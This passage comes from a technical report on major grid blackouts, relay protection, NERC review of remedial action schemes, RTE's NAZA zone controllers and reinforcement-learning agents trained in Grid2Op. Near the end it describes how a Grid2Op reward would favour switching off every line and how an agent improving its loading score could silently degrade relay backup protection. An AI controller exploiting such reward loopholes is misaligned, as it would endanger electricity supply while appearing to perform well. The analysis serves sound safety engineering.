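A controller that acts when ρ rises above 1 would not have acted before either of the first two failures. Its data would have shown Hanna–Juniper at 0.88 just before the conductor touched a tree. After the first outage, an N-1 check with correct data would have shown that losing Hanna–Juniper would push another line, Star–Juniper, over its emergency limit, and there were 27 minutes left to prevent that. But a controller usually takes its data from the same systems as the control room, so it would have used the same outdated model. It also would not have had the phone calls from neighbours and customers that eventually made FirstEnergy's staff doubt their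 screens.

### Northern Germany, 4 November 2006

In 2006, human operators chose the topology action that triggered a blackout in Europe. *System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, a report by UCTE, then the association of continental European grid operators, reconstructs the evening in detail.

A shipyard wanted to move a cruise ship down the river Ems and asked E.ON Netz, a German grid operator, to switch off a double 380-kilovolt line that crossed it. The neighbouring operators had checked the plan for the early hours of 5 November. The shipyard then asked for the line to be switched off three hours earlier. E.ON Netz agreed, but did not tell the neighbouring operators until 19:00 on 4 November. Its staff judged from experience, without a calculation, that the grid would still be N-1 secure. Their control centre had no software that ran such checks automatically.

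The operators opened the line's two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39. More than 600 MW shifted to the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line between E.ON Netz and its neighbour RWE. The two companies used different settings at their ends of that line.

| | Landesbergen (E.ON Netz) | Wehrendorf (RWE) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal limit | 2,000 A | 2,000 A |
| Highest current accepted | 2,550 A for up to an hour | 1,995 A |
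| Relay opens the line | 3,000 A | 2,100 A |

According to UCTE, E.ON's dispatchers did not know the settings at Wehrendorf, although RWE had supplied them in 2003 and mentioned them again by telephone that evening. The grid was no longer N-1 secure. UCTE's simulations show that losing either of two other lines would have pushed the current at Wehrendorf above 2,100 amperes.

From 22:02 the flow on the line rose by another 130 MW, mostly because of the usual changes in trade and generation around the top of the hour. At 22:08 RWE called to ask for urgent action. By then redispatch would have taken too long. E.ON's staff decided to join two busbars at Landesbergen, expecting this to lower the current by about 80 amperes. They did not calculate the effect first. In UCTE's simulation, the same action raises the current by 67 amperes and the flow from 1,225 to 1,274 MW, because power from the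 second busbar gains a path to the line.

They closed the coupler at 22:10:11. The line disconnected two seconds later, and 15 seconds after that the continental grid had broken into three parts. The western part was short of about 9,000 MW, and its frequency fell to around 49 hertz within eight seconds. Power plants producing some 10,900 MW then disconnected, many of them small wind and combined heat-and-power units that were required to stay connected only down to 49.5 hertz. Grid operators, mostly through automatic equipment, cut off about 17,000 MW of demand, nearly twice the original shortfall. More than 15 million households lost power. The north-east had a surplus of power, which drove its frequency up to 51.4 hertz.

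UCTE does not count the busbar decision as a cause, since the grid had been insecure for half an hour before it. That seems fair, because the flow was already so close to the relay's threshold that another small rise could have tripped the line.

The case still supports using software to test an action before carrying it out. A power-flow calculation takes seconds at most, and the staff had two minutes between the phone call and the switching. The calculation would have shown them that the current would rise, provided that the model included enough of the neighbouring grid. Line loading alone would have been misleading, because the relay at Wehrendorf opened the line at ρ = 1.05. A controller designed to allow several minutes for dealing with a small thermal overload would have suited the limit at the other end of the line, but not the one at Wehrendorf.

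### Croatia, 8 January 2021

The European grid split again in 2021. *System separation in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area on 8 January 2021* (2021), by UCTE's successor ENTSO-E, traces the split to a 400-kilovolt busbar coupler in the Ernestinovo substation in Croatia, which opened because it was carrying too much current.

The coupler had linked lines to the north-west, towards the rest of Croatia and Hungary, with lines to the south-east, towards Bosnia and Serbia. When it opened, the power that had passed through it moved to neighbouring lines and overloaded them. According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, the line between Subotica and Novi Sad in Serbia disconnected at 14:04:48.9, distance relays opened more lines, and by 14:05:08.6 the grid was in two parts.

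This split did far less harm than the one in 2006. In *The systems and processes worked correctly*, Bos (2021) reports for the Swiss grid operator that the frequency dipped to 49.745 hertz and that operators reconnected the two parts after about an hour. ACER's *Continental Europe electricity system separation incident 8 January 2021* (2021) found no major effect on consumers.

A controller that watches only lines could easily miss this danger. Many power-flow models treat a substation with a closed coupler as a single node, so the coupler has no flow or loading in the model. An agent that moves lines between busbars changes the current through the coupler, and may overload it while every ρ the agent can observe improves. To avoid this, the designer has to include couplers in the lists of both monitored elements and contingencies. An agent that acts every five minutes would also have been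 too slow to respond in the 20 seconds between the first line trip and the split, so it could have helped only by preparing the grid beforehand.

### South-east Europe, 21 June 2024

In the western Balkans on 21 June 2024, trees again caused the first failures, but this time the cascade ended in a voltage collapse. Temperatures were above 40 °C, air conditioning made up 30% to 35% of consumption, and the area was importing a lot of power over heavily loaded lines. According to ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in South-East Europe on 21 June 2024* (2025), grid operators and regional coordination centres had checked the grid beforehand and judged it N-1 secure.

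At 12:09 a 400-kilovolt line in Montenegro disconnected because the conductor was too close to vegetation. Twelve minutes later a 400-kilovolt line between Albania and Greece failed for the same reason. Three 220-kilovolt lines then opened almost at once because their relays measured too much current, and the undersea cable between Italy and Montenegro disconnected as well. With so few lines left to bring in power, the voltage collapsed. By 12:24 most of Albania, Montenegro and Bosnia and Herzegovina, and part of Croatia, had no electricity.

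ENTSO-E lists several root causes besides the trees. After the first outage, the operators' N-1 checks did not reveal that another failure would overload the remaining lines. The area had too little equipment to support the voltage, and nobody recognised that it was close to voltage instability. Transformers that automatically raised the customers' voltage made the collapse worse.

Of the five events, this one is probably the best case for an automated controller that checks contingencies. Twelve minutes is more than two steps of the simulator in which researchers train their agents, and a calculation that covered the right lines could have revealed the danger. Those lines belonged to several countries, though, and ENTSO-E recommends that operators reconsider how much of their neighbours' grids they include in real-time checks. Demand was also so high and local voltage support so weak that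 rerouting the flow might not have been enough, and the only effective measure may have been to disconnect some customers. A controller that used DC flows, which ignore voltage, could not have checked whether rerouting would work.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout resulted from excessive voltage and did not begin with an overload. It was the first in Europe with that cause and the most severe in more than 20 years, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The trade site Digital Substation reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, all of their mainland consumption, and that the grid counted as N-1 secure that morning.

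High voltage is closely related to low line loading. A line's magnetic field absorbs reactive power, but its electric field produces it. The net amount the line supplies to the grid is approximately

$$Q = B V^2 - X I^2$$

where $V$ is the voltage, $I$ the current, $X$ the reactance, and $B$ a constant that reflects the line's capacitance. On a heavily loaded line the second term dominates and the voltage tends to fall, as in the Balkans. On a lightly loaded line the first term dominates and the voltage tends to rise.

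In the half hour before the blackout, power swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Spanish and French operators damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. This worked, but it also reduced the loading on the lines, which raised the voltage. Large wind and solar plants then cut their output by about 500 MW. Under Spanish rules these plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less just as the grid needed them to absorb more. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, rooftop solar systems also switched off as the voltage rose. From 12:32:57 the disconnections followed one another within seconds.

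| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces begin to disconnect, 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France have disconnected |

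Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage climbed further. Hidden relay faults contributed. Some relays disconnected plants at voltages the rules required the plants to withstand, and some tripped without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* puts the 400-kilovolt grid at 417.9 kilovolts when the first transformer tripped, within the usual European ceiling of 420.

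Spain had shunt reactors, coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, and about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff had to switch in the rest by hand and did not have time. They had disconnected some only minutes earlier, when the swings had briefly pulled the voltage down. The automatic schemes worked as designed, but their designers had planned for a shortage of generation. When the frequency fell, the schemes disconnected customers, which reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage further, as the think tank Agora Energiewende points out.

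Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, concluded that the series of events went far beyond what the N-1 rule covers. ENTSO-E's panel found no single cause, but the contributing factors it listed include Spain's wide permitted voltage range and the manual operation of the reactors. UCTE's 2006 definition of N-1 was stricter than a check of line flows, since no probable single event was supposed to trigger a cascade. Spain lost one transformer, and the 355 MW supplied through it, 24 seconds before complete separation. The voltage was already rising by then, so the transformer was not the only cause. Still, a grid in that condition was secure only in that its line flows were within limits.

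For a controller that monitors line loading, this is the most troubling of the five cases. The values of ρ would have looked reassuring and improved as the danger grew. Such a controller also reconnects lines and reduces long-distance flows to improve its score. An agent trained for the 2019 competition, in which the simulator controlled voltage, would have had no incentive to avoid these measures when the voltage was already high, and might have taken more of them.

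Three weeks later, on 18 May 2025, high voltage caused a blackout in North Macedonia. ENTSO-E (2026) found that the grid ran above 420 kilovolts until every transformer between the 400- and 110-kilovolt networks disconnected.

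## Protective relays and automatic emergency schemes

Relays opened most of the lines in the cascades above, and many of those relays were working as their owners had set them. Relays and the automatic schemes that trip generators or disconnect customers already act on the grid without waiting for a person, so a learned controller would have to work alongside both.

### How a relay detects a fault

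A short circuit, or fault, typically draws several times the normal current and pulls down the voltage around it. An overcurrent relay responds to the current alone. Its owner chooses a threshold, the pickup current, and a curve that sets the delay before the relay trips. A common one is the "standard inverse" curve:

$$t = k\,\frac{0.14}{M^{0.02}-1}$$

Here $t$ is the delay in seconds, $M$ is the current divided by the pickup current, and $k$ is a multiplier the owner selects. With $k = 1$, the relay trips after 3 seconds at ten times the pickup current, 10 seconds at twice and 73 seconds at 1.1 times. These delays give the relay closest to a fault time to clear it first, but they are much less suitable for overloads. The conductor in the earlier examples, starting at 60 °C, could carry 10% more than its limit for about 16 minutes, but a relay with its pickup current set at that limit would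 open the line after 73 seconds.

A distance relay uses voltage as well. Every kilometre of line has roughly the same impedance, which is the combined effect of resistance and reactance. During a fault, the ratio of voltage to current therefore shows how far away the fault is. A 100-kilometre line at 400 kilovolts has an impedance of about 30 ohms. If the relay at one end measures 15 ohms, the fault is about halfway along.

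The owner divides this distance into zones with different delays. In the table, the next line is 200 kilometres long and has an impedance of 60 ohms.

| Zone | Typical reach | In the example | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% of the relay's own line | 24 Ω | None |
| 2 | 120% of its own line | 36 Ω | 0.3 to 0.5 seconds |
| 3 | Its own line and the next, plus 20% | 108 Ω | A second or more |

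Zone 1 stops short of the far end because a small measuring error could otherwise make the relay trip for a fault on the next line. Zone 2 covers the rest of the line. Zone 3 is a backup in case the relay or breaker at the next substation fails.

Zone 3 reaches so far that heavy load can fall inside it. For a line delivering power $S$ at voltage $V$, the relay measures an impedance of

$$|Z| = \frac{V^2}{S}$$

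Higher load and lower voltage both reduce the impedance. If the voltage falls by 15% and the power stays the same, the impedance falls by 28%.

The relay can partly distinguish load from faults by timing. In a fault the current wave lags the voltage wave by around 80°, whereas load current usually lags by 30° or less. Many relays therefore use a circular zone that reaches furthest at the fault angle. For a lag of $\varphi$ and a reach of $Z_r$, the relay trips when

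$$|Z| < Z_r \cos(80^\circ - \varphi)$$

At 30°, the 108-ohm zone shrinks to 69 ohms. If the line's thermal limit is 2,000 amperes, its load enters Zone 3 at 166% of that limit when the voltage is normal, but at 141% when the voltage falls to 85% of normal. After its time delay, the relay then opens the line even though there is no fault.

### The loadability rule

Zone 3 relays helped spread the 2003 blackout by tripping under heavy load. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's mandatory reliability rules, responded with standard PRC-023. FERC approved the first version in *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010). The standard prohibits relay settings that would limit how much a line can carry in an emergency. It applies to relays that respond to load current, chiefly on lines of 200 kilovolts and above.

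Owners can choose from several criteria for setting line relays. Under the main one, a relay must not operate at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating for the loading duration closest to four hours. If the owner has published a 15-minute rating for real-time use, the relay may instead be set not to operate at or below 115% of that rating. In either case, the owner checks the setting at 85% of normal voltage, with the current lagging the voltage by 30°.

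If the 2,000 amperes in the example are a four-hour rating, the relay setting does not meet the requirement, because the relay would trip at 141% of that rating. The owner could shorten the Zone 3 reach from 108 ohms to about 101, which still covers both lines but with less margin. A modern relay can also exclude the part of the circle where load falls.

The margin between equipment's emergency rating and its relay's trip setting gives staff time to relieve an overload before the relay disconnects the equipment. In the American Southwest in 2011, two transformers at the Coachella Valley substation had almost no margin. Their emergency rating was 110% of their normal rating, and their relays tripped at 127%. According to FERC and NERC (2012), both disconnected within 40 seconds of the loss of a major line. The investigators recommended following the PRC-023 guideline for transformers, under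 which relays should permit loads of at least 150% of the nameplate rating or 115% of the highest emergency rating, whichever is greater.

A controller that acts every five minutes would be too slow for margins this narrow. It would need to know each relay's threshold and delay as well as the thermal limit, as on the German line that tripped in 2006.

### Remedial action schemes and load shedding

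A remedial action scheme protects an area of the grid instead of one piece of equipment. In a typical case, a power plant sends its output over two lines, and neither can carry the plant's full output alone. The scheme monitors both lines and reduces the plant's output if either disconnects. It needs to be armed, or ready to act, only when the plant is producing more than a single line can carry, which might be when the combined flow exceeds 500 MW.

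Once the scheme is armed, devices at the substations send a signal when a breaker opens, a logic controller matches that signal to a planned action, and a second signal goes out to trip the generator or disconnect the load. All this has to happen in a fraction of a second if the scheme is meant to keep generators from losing synchronism, but a scheme that protects against thermal overload can take several seconds or longer.

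Underfrequency load shedding is simpler and covers more of the grid. Relays at many substations measure the local frequency, and each disconnects a group of customers when the frequency drops below a set value. These relays are always armed and need no communication with one another. They have to be quick because frequency falls fast when generation is short:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0}{2H}\cdot\frac{\Delta P}{P}$$

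$f_0$ is the nominal frequency, and $\Delta P/P$ is the power shortage as a share of the generators' capacity. $H$ is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply power equal to that capacity. If $H$ is 5 seconds, a 20% shortage initially lowers the frequency of a 50-hertz grid by 1 hertz per second. In continental Europe, the mandatory steps for disconnecting demand begin at 49 hertz and end at 48 hertz, when the relays should have disconnected roughly 45% of demand.

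### Southern California, 8 September 2011

In the Southwest blackout, two automatic schemes worked as designed and still made the emergency worse. The blackout began when a 500-kilovolt line from Arizona towards San Diego disconnected. The power shifted to lower-voltage lines further north and to Path 44, a group of five 230-kilovolt lines running south to San Diego from the San Onofre nuclear plant. A separation scheme at San Onofre was set to open all five lines if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amperes.

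A second scheme monitored the S Line, which linked San Diego's grid to that of the Imperial Irrigation District, a utility to the east. It was meant to protect a transformer on the Imperial side. If too much power flowed towards Imperial, the scheme would first trip generators in Mexico that fed the line, and then open the line. FERC and NERC give the following sequence.

| Time | Event | Current on Path 44 |
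|---|---|---|
| 15:35:40 | Two transformers near Yuma trip | 7,400 A |
| By 15:37:42 | More transformers and a power plant trip | 7,800 A |
| 15:37:55 | A Zone 3 relay opens a line that supplied Imperial | 8,400 A |
| 15:37:58 | The S Line scheme trips 432 MW of generation | 9,500 A |
| 15:38:02 | The S Line scheme opens the S Line | 8,700 A |
| 15:38:21 | The separation scheme opens all five lines | 0 |

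The generators in Mexico had been helping to supply San Diego, so tripping them drew more power down Path 44. The transformer the S Line scheme protected was loaded to 38% of its normal rating, and its own relay would not have tripped it below 178%.

FERC and NERC simulated other responses by the S Line scheme. If it had opened only the line and left the generators running, the current would have settled at about 7,730 amperes, and only Imperial would have lost power. If it had done nothing, the current would have stayed above 8,000 amperes and San Diego would still have separated. Nobody had studied the combination of actions that caused the harm. The regional reliability body had classified the S Line scheme as local protection, so it received no periodic review. Southern California Edison, the utility that owned the separation scheme, had classified it as a "safety net" and believed that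 this exempted it from study.

Operators at California's grid company were trying to bring Path 44 below its 2,500 MW limit and believed they had 30 minutes. They had no alarm for the separation scheme and did not know how close it was to operating. San Diego's utility later estimated that it could have disconnected 240 MW of demand within two and a half minutes, but nobody had told it to. An automated controller given the same limit and the same 30 minutes would have made the same mistake.

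Load shedding could not prevent a blackout in the separated area. San Diego's relays disconnected about 3,080 MW of demand in just over a second. In the Mexican part, relays shed 512 MW, but generators producing 590 MW tripped at almost the same time, offsetting the reduction in demand. Frequency levelled off briefly at around 57.2 hertz, but three San Diego generators disconnected because they were set to do so at 57.3 hertz. Within 17 seconds of the separation, the whole area was blacked out, and about 2.7 million customers across the region had lost power.

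### How a new scheme is approved

NERC's current rule, *Remedial Action Schemes* (PRC-012, 2023), requires someone other than the owner to examine every scheme. It is the closest thing North American grids have to an approval process for automation that could itself cause a blackout.

| When | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Before the scheme enters service | The regional reliability coordinator reviews it, normally within four months, and the owner resolves every problem found |
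| Every five years | A planning coordinator checks that it still works on the present grid and does not interact badly with other schemes or relays |
| Every six years | The owner tests its functions, in one piece or by segments |
| After it operates, or fails to | The owner analyses what happened within 120 days |
| After anyone finds a deficiency | The owner produces a plan to correct it within six months |

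NERC gives the initial review to the reliability coordinator because the coordinator can observe a wide area and is less likely to have a commercial interest in the scheme. The first five-year evaluations were due on 1 January 2026, according to Texas RE (2025), which enforces the rules in Texas.

The review covers the risk that the scheme may fail to act when needed and the risk that it may act when not needed. To guard against the first, PRC-012 requires that the grid still meet its performance standard if any one component of the scheme breaks down. Owners often install duplicate equipment, but they can also arm more generation for tripping than necessary, so that enough still trips if one signal is lost.

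A scheme can also fail by acting when nothing is wrong. If a single malfunction could set it off, the grid has to survive the result without instability, cascading, overloads or unacceptable voltages. In FERC and NERC's simulations, accidental operation of the San Onofre scheme on an otherwise normal day with high demand could have caused a voltage collapse around San Diego. One safeguard against accidental operation is voting, in which the scheme acts only if several devices detect the same condition.

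PRC-012 sets looser requirements for schemes that could not contribute to a cascade, either by failing or by operating by mistake. The reliability coordinator can designate these schemes "limited impact", which exempts them from the single-component tests and requires functional testing only every 12 years. They still need the five-year evaluation, so a scheme like the one on the S Line can no longer go unexamined because of its label.

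Parts of this process would suit a learned controller well. The test for unwanted operation does not depend on how the controller chooses its actions, so reviewers could check whether the grid would survive each permitted action at the worst plausible moment. This is practical for a dozen actions, but thousands of actions taken in sequence would produce too many combinations to check.

Other parts of PRC-012 suit learned policies poorly. The standard addresses component failures, but a neural network can choose a harmful action when all the hardware works. Functional tests check that a scheme responds as expected to known conditions, and a learned policy has far too many possible inputs to test this way. An owner may lower an arming threshold from 500 to 450 MW without a new review, but must seek approval for changes to the logic that go beyond correcting errors. Under that rule, each retrained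 policy would need its own review, so an agent that kept learning in service would quickly lose its approval.

### Automation that already manages thermal limits

RTE has put automatic congestion control into service in France without using a learned policy. The controllers are called NAZA, a French abbreviation for "new adaptive zone automatons", and each manages a zone of about ten substations at 63 or 90 kilovolts, where much of the new wind and solar power enters the grid. In its network plan, RTE (2025) accepts more curtailment so that it can build fewer lines, and pays producers for lost output. Curtailing small amounts in many places at the right moment is too much work for staff to do by hand.

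NAZA uses model predictive control. The controller reads the present flows, uses a model of the zone to predict how they would respond to different orders, and finds the cheapest set of orders that keeps every line within its limit. It sends the first order, measures the result and calculates again. In simplified form, it chooses the changes $\Delta u_j$ in each plant's or battery's output that minimise total cost subject to

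$$\Big|F_\ell + \sum_j s_{\ell j}\,\Delta u_j\Big| \le \bar F_\ell$$

for every line $\ell$, where $F_\ell$ is the present flow, $\bar F_\ell$ the limit, and $s_{\ell j}$ the change in flow per megawatt of change at plant $j$.

Suppose a line with a 60 MW limit carries 66 MW. Cutting one wind farm's output by 1 MW reduces the flow on the line by 0.8 MW, while cutting another's by 1 MW reduces it by 0.3 MW. The controller can remove the 6 MW overload by cutting the first farm by 7.5 MW or the second by 20 MW. If both cost the same per megawatt, it cuts the first. If the flow then falls by less than the model predicted, the controller detects the shortfall in the next measurement and corrects it. A conventional remedial action scheme performs its planned action once, without this correction.

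*Certification of MPC-based zonal controller security properties using accuracy-aware machine learning proxies* (Houdouin, Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) lists three kinds of action for NAZA: charging or discharging batteries, changing the topology and curtailing renewable output. In an early RTE plan, *Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries*, the controller would send orders every five seconds and use both permanent and emergency ratings. It would have no forecast, so a scheduler above it would do the N-1 analysis and prepare the batteries in advance. The controllers receive measurements and send curtailment orders over RTE's existing remote-control network. *Use of co-simulation for zonal congestion management systems* (2026) describes how RTE's engineers simulated the grid, that network and the controllers together to find out whether the communications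 were good enough.

The controllers are now spreading beyond the first trial zones. The French energy regulator, CRE (2026), reported in January that deployment had accelerated.

RTE also wants to know how likely a controller is to keep every line within its limit, even when its engineers can read the controller's equations. Estimating this by simulating random weather takes too long because failures occur only in rare, extreme conditions. Houdouin and colleagues train a statistical model to predict the line loadings and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. They accept clear predictions, run the full simulation for doubtful ones, and widen the final margin of error to allow for wrong predictions. This saved a good deal of time on a small test network with constant demand, DC flows and a controller that could only curtail. They had not yet tried it on a real French zone or on scenarios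 that unfold over time.

Grid operators in Germany are testing corrective operation on the transmission grid with large batteries called grid boosters. Energy-Storage.news' *Fluence bags second German ‘Grid Booster’ project, with TSO TenneT* explains that a booster can replace the line capacity that the N-1 rule keeps in reserve, so the lines can carry more power in normal operation.

For example, the corridor of three 400 MW lines from the previous section may carry 800 MW without a booster, or 900 MW with a 100 MW battery near the city. If a line fails at 900 MW, the flow on each of the other two rises to 450 MW, or ρ = 1.125. Within seconds, the battery supplies 100 MW to the city while plants at the sending end reduce their output by 100 MW or another battery there absorbs it, and the flow on each line returns to 400 MW. Staff then have until the battery runs down to arrange redispatch.

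If the booster failed to respond, the lines would still take nearly 15 minutes to overheat, so staff would have a second chance, as long as the relays tolerated 112.5% of the limit. At the 105% setting in the earlier example, the relays would probably open both lines before the battery had finished responding. This kind of corrective operation relies on both slow heating and relay settings high enough to tolerate the temporary overload.

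The pilot plant at Kupferzell in south-western Germany should deliver 250 MW for an hour, according to stadt+werk's *Airbag für das Stromnetz*. Its developers first aimed to start it in 2025, according to EnBW, the local grid operator's parent company. The national grid development plan's *Netzbooster Pilotanlage Kupferzell* later listed 2026. A second project, Amprion's *Decentralised Grid Booster*, divides another 250 MW among five sites in Bavaria. Batteries planned by a third grid operator, TenneT, bring the announced total to 700 MW.

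### Where a learned controller meets the relays

In *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*, Parisot (2025) describes three layers of automation at RTE. Relays act within milliseconds at a single substation, zone controllers act within seconds, and central optimisation works over minutes to days. The central layer sets the zone controllers' targets, while the relays remain the last resort for protecting equipment and people.

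A learned agent like those in the RTE competitions would belong in the central layer, with no ability to block or delay a relay. This separation limits the damage the agent could do to equipment, but it protects the supply of electricity much less. If the agent overloads a line, a relay may disconnect the line to protect the conductor, and that outage may start a cascade.

The agent can also weaken the relays without touching them, because their settings assume a certain topology. Take the distance relay from the start of this section, and suppose a fault occurs 100 kilometres into the next line. The relay measures

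$$Z = Z_1 + \left(1 + \frac{I_B}{I_A}\right) Z_2$$

$Z_1$ is the impedance of the relay's own line, 30 ohms, and $Z_2$ is the impedance from the next substation to the fault, also 30 ohms. $I_A$ is the fault current through the relay, and $I_B$ is the current that other lines at the next substation feed into the same fault. If there are no other sources, the relay measures 60 ohms, well inside its 108-ohm Zone 3. If the agent then joins two busbars at that substation, and the newly connected lines supply twice as much fault current as the relay's own line, the measured impedance rises to 120 ohms. The fault is now outside Zone 3, so the relay no longer provides backup protection against it.

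Splitting busbars instead makes faults seem closer to a relay, which may then trip for a fault that another relay should have cleared. Opening lines also affects overcurrent relays, because it usually reduces the fault current. If the current falls from ten times the pickup current to five, the standard inverse curve lengthens the delay from 3 seconds to 4.3. NERC considers it essential to reliability that relays at different substations operate in a planned order, and unequal changes in delay can upset that order.

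None of this appears in ρ. The grid can run for months with a gap in its backup protection, and the gap becomes apparent only when a fault coincides with a failed relay or breaker. A simulator that omits faults and relays gives the agent no reason to avoid topologies that create such a gap.

Topology actions can also invalidate a remedial action scheme. In one of NERC's examples, a scheme monitors two lines from a power plant. The owner then connects additional customers partway along one line, which creates a third line section to monitor, so the scheme needs new logic and a new review. An agent that rearranges a substation could change the grid just as much in five minutes, and the scheme would still apply its old logic.

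Fast and slow controllers could also work against each other. Suppose a zone controller curtails a wind farm to relieve a line. The agent observes the lower flow and reverses a switching action that had been helping. The flow rises again, and the zone controller curtails more. To prevent this, the agent would need information about which relief was temporary, and its training would have to include the zone controller.

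The most direct safeguard is to restrict the agent to a short list of topologies for which protection engineers have already checked the relay settings and emergency schemes. Some modern relays can store several groups of settings and change between them when the topology changes, but that change can itself fail. A short list would also lose much of the flexibility that makes switching attractive, because a single large substation can have millions of possible arrangements and a protection department could check only a tiny fraction of them by hand.

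## How an agent learns to relieve overloads

Most agents choose from a short list of switching actions because the full range is too large to search. Their designers select these actions for their effect on line loading, without considering relay settings. Most of this research uses RTE's simulator Grid2Op, so its rules largely determine what the agents learn.

### The task in Grid2Op

An episode in Grid2Op replays a prepared series of production and consumption values at five-minute intervals, often covering a week or a month. At each step, the agent observes line loadings, switch positions, voltages and how long each line has been overloaded. It does not receive the actual production and consumption values for later steps.

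The agent can move elements between the two busbars of a substation, switch a line in or out, change the output of power plants, or charge and discharge batteries where the grid has them. In the agents that van der Sar and colleagues reviewed, the learned policy usually chooses only busbar arrangements, while fixed rules or a conventional optimiser handle the rest.

By default, the agent may change one substation and one line per step, according to Grid2Op's *Parameters*. Designers can add a cooldown, during which the agent cannot switch the same equipment again. The default is zero, but *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues, 2020) sets it to 15 minutes for substations. The agent in that paper observes 324 numbers on a grid of 14 substations. For a grid of 36 substations, the count is 1,266, according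 to *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (2021).

After each action, Grid2Op loads the next production and consumption values, calculates the flows and applies a simple model of protective relays. A line opens if it stays above its limit for more than two steps, or ten minutes. It opens at once above a higher threshold, which is twice the limit in Grid2Op's standard settings and 1.5 times in the tests by Subramanian and colleagues. After a line opens, according to Grid2Op's documentation, the program recalculates the flows and checks every line again, so several lines can fail in succession within one step. An overloaded line that opens stays out of service for ten steps.

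This is a crude model of both conductors and relays. The conductor from the earlier sections, starting at 60 °C, would pass its 80 °C limit in about two minutes at ρ = 1.9 and in about 45 minutes at ρ = 1.01, but Grid2Op allows ten minutes in both cases. The relay at Wehrendorf in 2006 opened its line within seconds at ρ = 1.05. An agent trained under Grid2Op's rules can learn to rely on having ten minutes when a real line may trip sooner.

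The episode ends early if a load or generator is disconnected, if the grid splits into separate parts, or if the power-flow equations have no solution. Since version 1.11.0, designers can let an episode continue after a load or generator is disconnected, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Grid2Op*, but the option is off by default. Failing the N-1 rule does not end an episode, so an agent can leave the grid one failure away from collapse for a whole month and still complete the task, unless the designer adds an opponent (a program that disconnects lines without warning).

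The rules for ending an episode also close a loophole in the reward. One common reward adds up the spare capacity on every line:

$$R = \sum_e \max(0,\ 1-\rho_e^2)$$

A line at ρ = 0.5 earns 0.75, and a line at ρ = 0.9 earns 0.19. A disconnected line carries no current and earns the full 1, so this reward alone would favour switching off every line (Grid2Op tutorial, 2020). Ending the episode when customers lose their supply removes that incentive. Another weakness is that an overloaded line earns zero whether its ρ is 1.01 or 1.9.

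Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, compared six rewards on the 14-substation grid. The simplest reward, which gave 1 for every step survived and 0 for a failure or a forbidden action, worked best. At its peak, the agent lasted 98% of the available steps on average. With a reward that combined costs, overloads, spare capacity and distance from the usual topology, the agent reached only 56%. But the survival reward is the same for a running grid at ρ = 0.6 as for one at ρ = 0.99.

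### Why the choice is so large

At a substation with $n$ connected elements, of which $m$ are generators, loads or batteries, the number of possible arrangements is

$$2^{n-1} - (2^m - 1)$$

Each element can go on either of two busbars, which gives $2^n$ assignments. Half of these are mirror images, since exchanging the busbars changes nothing. The second term removes arrangements that would leave a generator, load or battery on a busbar with no line. A substation with four lines, one generator and one load therefore has $2^5 - 3 = 29$ arrangements. Van der Sar and colleagues give these totals for three common test grids:

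| Substations | Busbar arrangements | Line-switching actions |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 178 | 19 |
| 36 | 66,810 | 58 |
| 118 | 72,957 | 178 |

The largest substations account for most of the possible arrangements. A single substation with 17 elements has up to 65,536, nearly as many as the whole 36-substation grid. This is why the total can grow so little between grids of 36 and 118 substations.

The agent chooses one arrangement at a time, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Subramanian and colleagues allowed only 112 arrangements on their 14-substation grid, yet these combine into more than 23 million topologies. On the 36-substation grid, two successive steps offer about 4.5 billion sequences. Even looking one step ahead is slow. If a power-flow calculation takes 10 milliseconds, trying every arrangement on this grid once takes 11 minutes, more than twice the length of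 a step.

### The usual procedure

Designers deal with this by combining the neural network with rules. The first rule keeps the agent idle until some line's ρ passes an activation threshold, which averages 0.93 across the agents van der Sar and colleagues reviewed. This avoids needless switching and spares the network from having to learn to do nothing in calm hours. But it also prevents the agent from preparing for a failure while every line is below the threshold.

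Once active, the agent considers only a reduced list of actions. Designers usually compile this list by simulating all the actions in many stressed situations and keeping those that most often give the lowest ρ. For the 36-substation grid, most lists contain 0.3% to 1.6% of the arrangements, and one that several teams have used or extended has 208 entries. General engineering rules remove far fewer arrangements. For example, requiring at least two lines on every busbar in use still leaves 65,985 arrangements.

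A list compiled this way can omit an action that helps only in combination with another. On the 14-substation grid, Zetto and colleagues' agent learned faster and more steadily with 203 actions than with shorter lists of 142 or 82. An agent can manage a grid that small without a short list, but it needs one for the larger grids.

The neural network ranks the actions on the list. The agent simulates the top few and takes the one with the lowest predicted maximum ρ. Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* describes several ways to do this, and by default Grid2Op does not limit the number of simulations.

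Other rules restore the grid afterwards. They reconnect lines as soon as the waiting time ends. When every ρ has fallen below a second threshold, typically between 0.8 and 0.95, they return the substations to the reference topology, in which all the elements of a substation share one busbar. Designers assume the grid is most robust in this layout. One team allowed the return only between 3 and 6 a.m., when flows are usually steadier.

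### An example with invented numbers

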